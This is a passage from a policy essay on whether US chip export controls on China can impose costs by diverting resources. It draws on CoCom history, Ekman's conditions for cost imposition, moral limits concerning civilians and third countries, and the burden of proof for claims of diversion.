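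The controls also drew Soviet resources into evasion. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents around the world were assigned to steal foreign technology. They could not do other spying at the same time, which is a diversion of sorts, but the technology they stole was valuable to Moscow. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Counting the diverted agents but not the technology they stole would make the embargo look much better than it was.

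*Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how American officials extended the list of controlled goods from finished products to manufacturing knowledge, and in the 1980s insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave companies more reason to cheat. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. The Soviet navy used the Japanese machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

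Relations between the allies suffered most when the United States tried to control European companies directly. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European firms working on a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher complained of layoffs in Britain and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts. The sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union, so the United States strained relations with its allies without achieving denial or diversion.

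Similar disputes over China could cost the allies more. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington has given TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers for their Chinese factories. The waivers reduce the allies' costs but also weaken the controls.

CoCom is a weaker guide to what China will build with the redirected money. The Soviet economy absorbed foreign technology so poorly that pushing Moscow to make its own substitutes carried little risk of creating a strong competitor. The later return, as defined in the invented example, was close to zero, and assuming a return that low for China would be rash.

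### Ekman's conditions

A measure expected to divert more resources than it costs may still be a bad choice if the rival is unlikely to respond as predicted. Ekman sets conditions for trying to impose costs on a rival, and the chip controls meet some of them better than others.

The rival must believe that it is competing in the chosen area. Otherwise it will not respond, and the side that acted will have wasted its money. China meets this condition in chips.

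The measure must not make war more likely. Ekman says a government should hold back when relations are precarious, however large the hardship differential. He adds that even a successful measure could backfire, because if the cost of an arms race fell on China's civilian economy, public discontent might lead the Chinese government to ignore its people or direct their anger at the United States. China called the November rule economic coercion but continued high-level talks with the United States, so there is no clear sign yet that the rule has made war more likely.

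The rival must also be unlikely to respond with a breakthrough that leaves it ahead. Judging this requires good knowledge of the rival's research, and the American record is not encouraging. The head of US Pacific Command said in 2009 that China's military capability had exceeded most intelligence estimates every year for about a decade. For chips, the main concern is a Chinese machine that can match ASML's best. Estimates of how long that would take range from ten to fifty years, which is too wide a range to be very reassuring.

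Support for the measure must last 15 to 20 years, through changes of government, wars and budget cuts. The chip controls do worst on this condition. Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Chinese planners who expect more such reversals have reason to build their own chip industry while buying as many American chips as they can whenever sales are allowed. The United States then denies China fewer chips and still faces a growing competitor.

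Ekman adds that allies must be able to do what a measure requires of them and bear its side effects. He also thinks the approach works better if an arms control agreement caps each side's military spending, because the rival must then take money from its other forces to respond. No such cap binds the United States and China. Even if one did, it would probably not cover subsidies for chip factories, which a government can describe as civilian.

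### Civilians and third countries

The invented example gives no weight to the 9 that came from civilian budgets. This follows Schelling, who saw no military advantage in an enemy's houses being cold. But a government could also count the civilian loss as a gain or as a harm.

The argument for treating it as a gain is that a strong economy eventually supports a strong military. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Blaine Luetkemeyer, then a Republican congressman, who argued on these grounds for stopping "everything going to China". Counting the full 9 as a gain would raise the better case from +4 to +13. But almost any suffering in the rival country would then count in a measure's favour, including cuts to hospitals with at most a remote connection to its army.

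People who think that foreign civilians matter in their own right would count their losses as a cost rather than a benefit. If each unit they lost counted as half a unit of harm, the better case would fall from +4 to −0.5. The rival's government bears much of the blame for its cuts because it chooses where to make them. But a government that imposes a measure in the hope of such cuts is using civilians' losses as a means, which is harder to excuse than merely foreseeing them. A reasonable rule would be never to count civilian hardship as a benefit, and to count it as a cost when it is severe and predictable.

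American strategists already accept some moral limits on cost imposition. Ekman notes that suicide bombers are very cheap and force an enemy to spend heavily on protection, yet the United States would not use them. He makes a similar point, less strongly, about free-floating mines and cluster munitions. These objections are to the methods, so they would still apply if the estimated cost to the enemy were higher.

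Third countries such as Malaysia and Thailand have a different complaint. They are not rivals of the United States, and many of their data centres signed Chinese customers when renting to them was legal. The US government can reply that these businesses profited from a gap in its controls and should have expected it to close. Singapore's government has said it does not condone companies using their presence there to get round other countries' laws. Still, a country that changes the rules for its own security owes those who relied on the old ones some consideration, such as time to adjust, quick decisions on licences, and clear rules for data centres with no Chinese customers. The 90-day period for existing suppliers provides a little of this, but the suspended orders suggest that the licensing process was not ready.

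### The weaker aircraft and the burden of proof

Ekman gave way when a colleague defended the weaker of two fighter programmes by saying that it would "impose costs". The colleague might have been right, but only if the expected gain from diverting the adversary's resources outweighed the aircraft's direct disadvantage. Suppose the weaker aircraft was directly worth 10 units less to the United States, and the adversary had a 30 percent chance of responding in a way that benefited the United States by 20 and a 10 percent chance of responding in a way that harmed it by 20. The expected gain from diversion would be 6 minus 2, or 4, which is less than the 10 lost by choosing the weaker aircraft. If the chance of the harmful response stayed the same, the chance of the good response would have to rise to 60 percent for the two programmes to be equal.

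A measure that fails on its direct effects should arguably need stronger evidence that it will divert an adversary's resources. The Pentagon could test the two aircraft and compare their prices, but it could only predict how the adversary's secretive officials would respond several years later. Anyone can make such a prediction to support a favourite programme, and nobody can refute it until long after the decision. Ekman also found that managers had begun using "cost imposition" to mean thrift in general, and he calls cost imposition too narrow a goal to pursue on its own.

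Ignoring diversion also biases decisions, because it assumes that the rival will not respond, which is often the least likely outcome. An analyst who looked only at German arms output would have underrated the Allied bombing, because they would not have counted the fighters and guns defending German cities as a loss. Ignoring the rival's response also hides harmful effects, such as the advantage that McNamara's multiple-warhead missiles gave to whoever fired first.

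The reply is right that diversion should always be counted, but estimates of it should meet the same standard of evidence whichever side they favour. A critic who says that chip controls will make Huawei a world leader is also predicting a rival's response, and should say what Huawei would have become without them. In practice, a measure with poor direct effects still needs stronger evidence of diversion, because the whole decision then depends on the least certain estimate.

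Officials could make claims of diversion easier to check by writing them down in advance. CNAS's *Why the United States Needs Economic Coercion Doctrine* (2026) recommends that before imposing an economic measure, policymakers state its objective, how the pressure should produce the result, and the conditions for escalating, adjusting or lifting it. It criticizes the sanctions on Russia after 2014 for lacking such a statement, and says the pressure therefore continued while Moscow adapted. For a claim of diversion, the statement should also name the budget expected to shrink, the response that would count as failure, and a date for comparing the two with what happened. Ekman's colleague would then have had to name the adversary's programme that was expected to lose resources.
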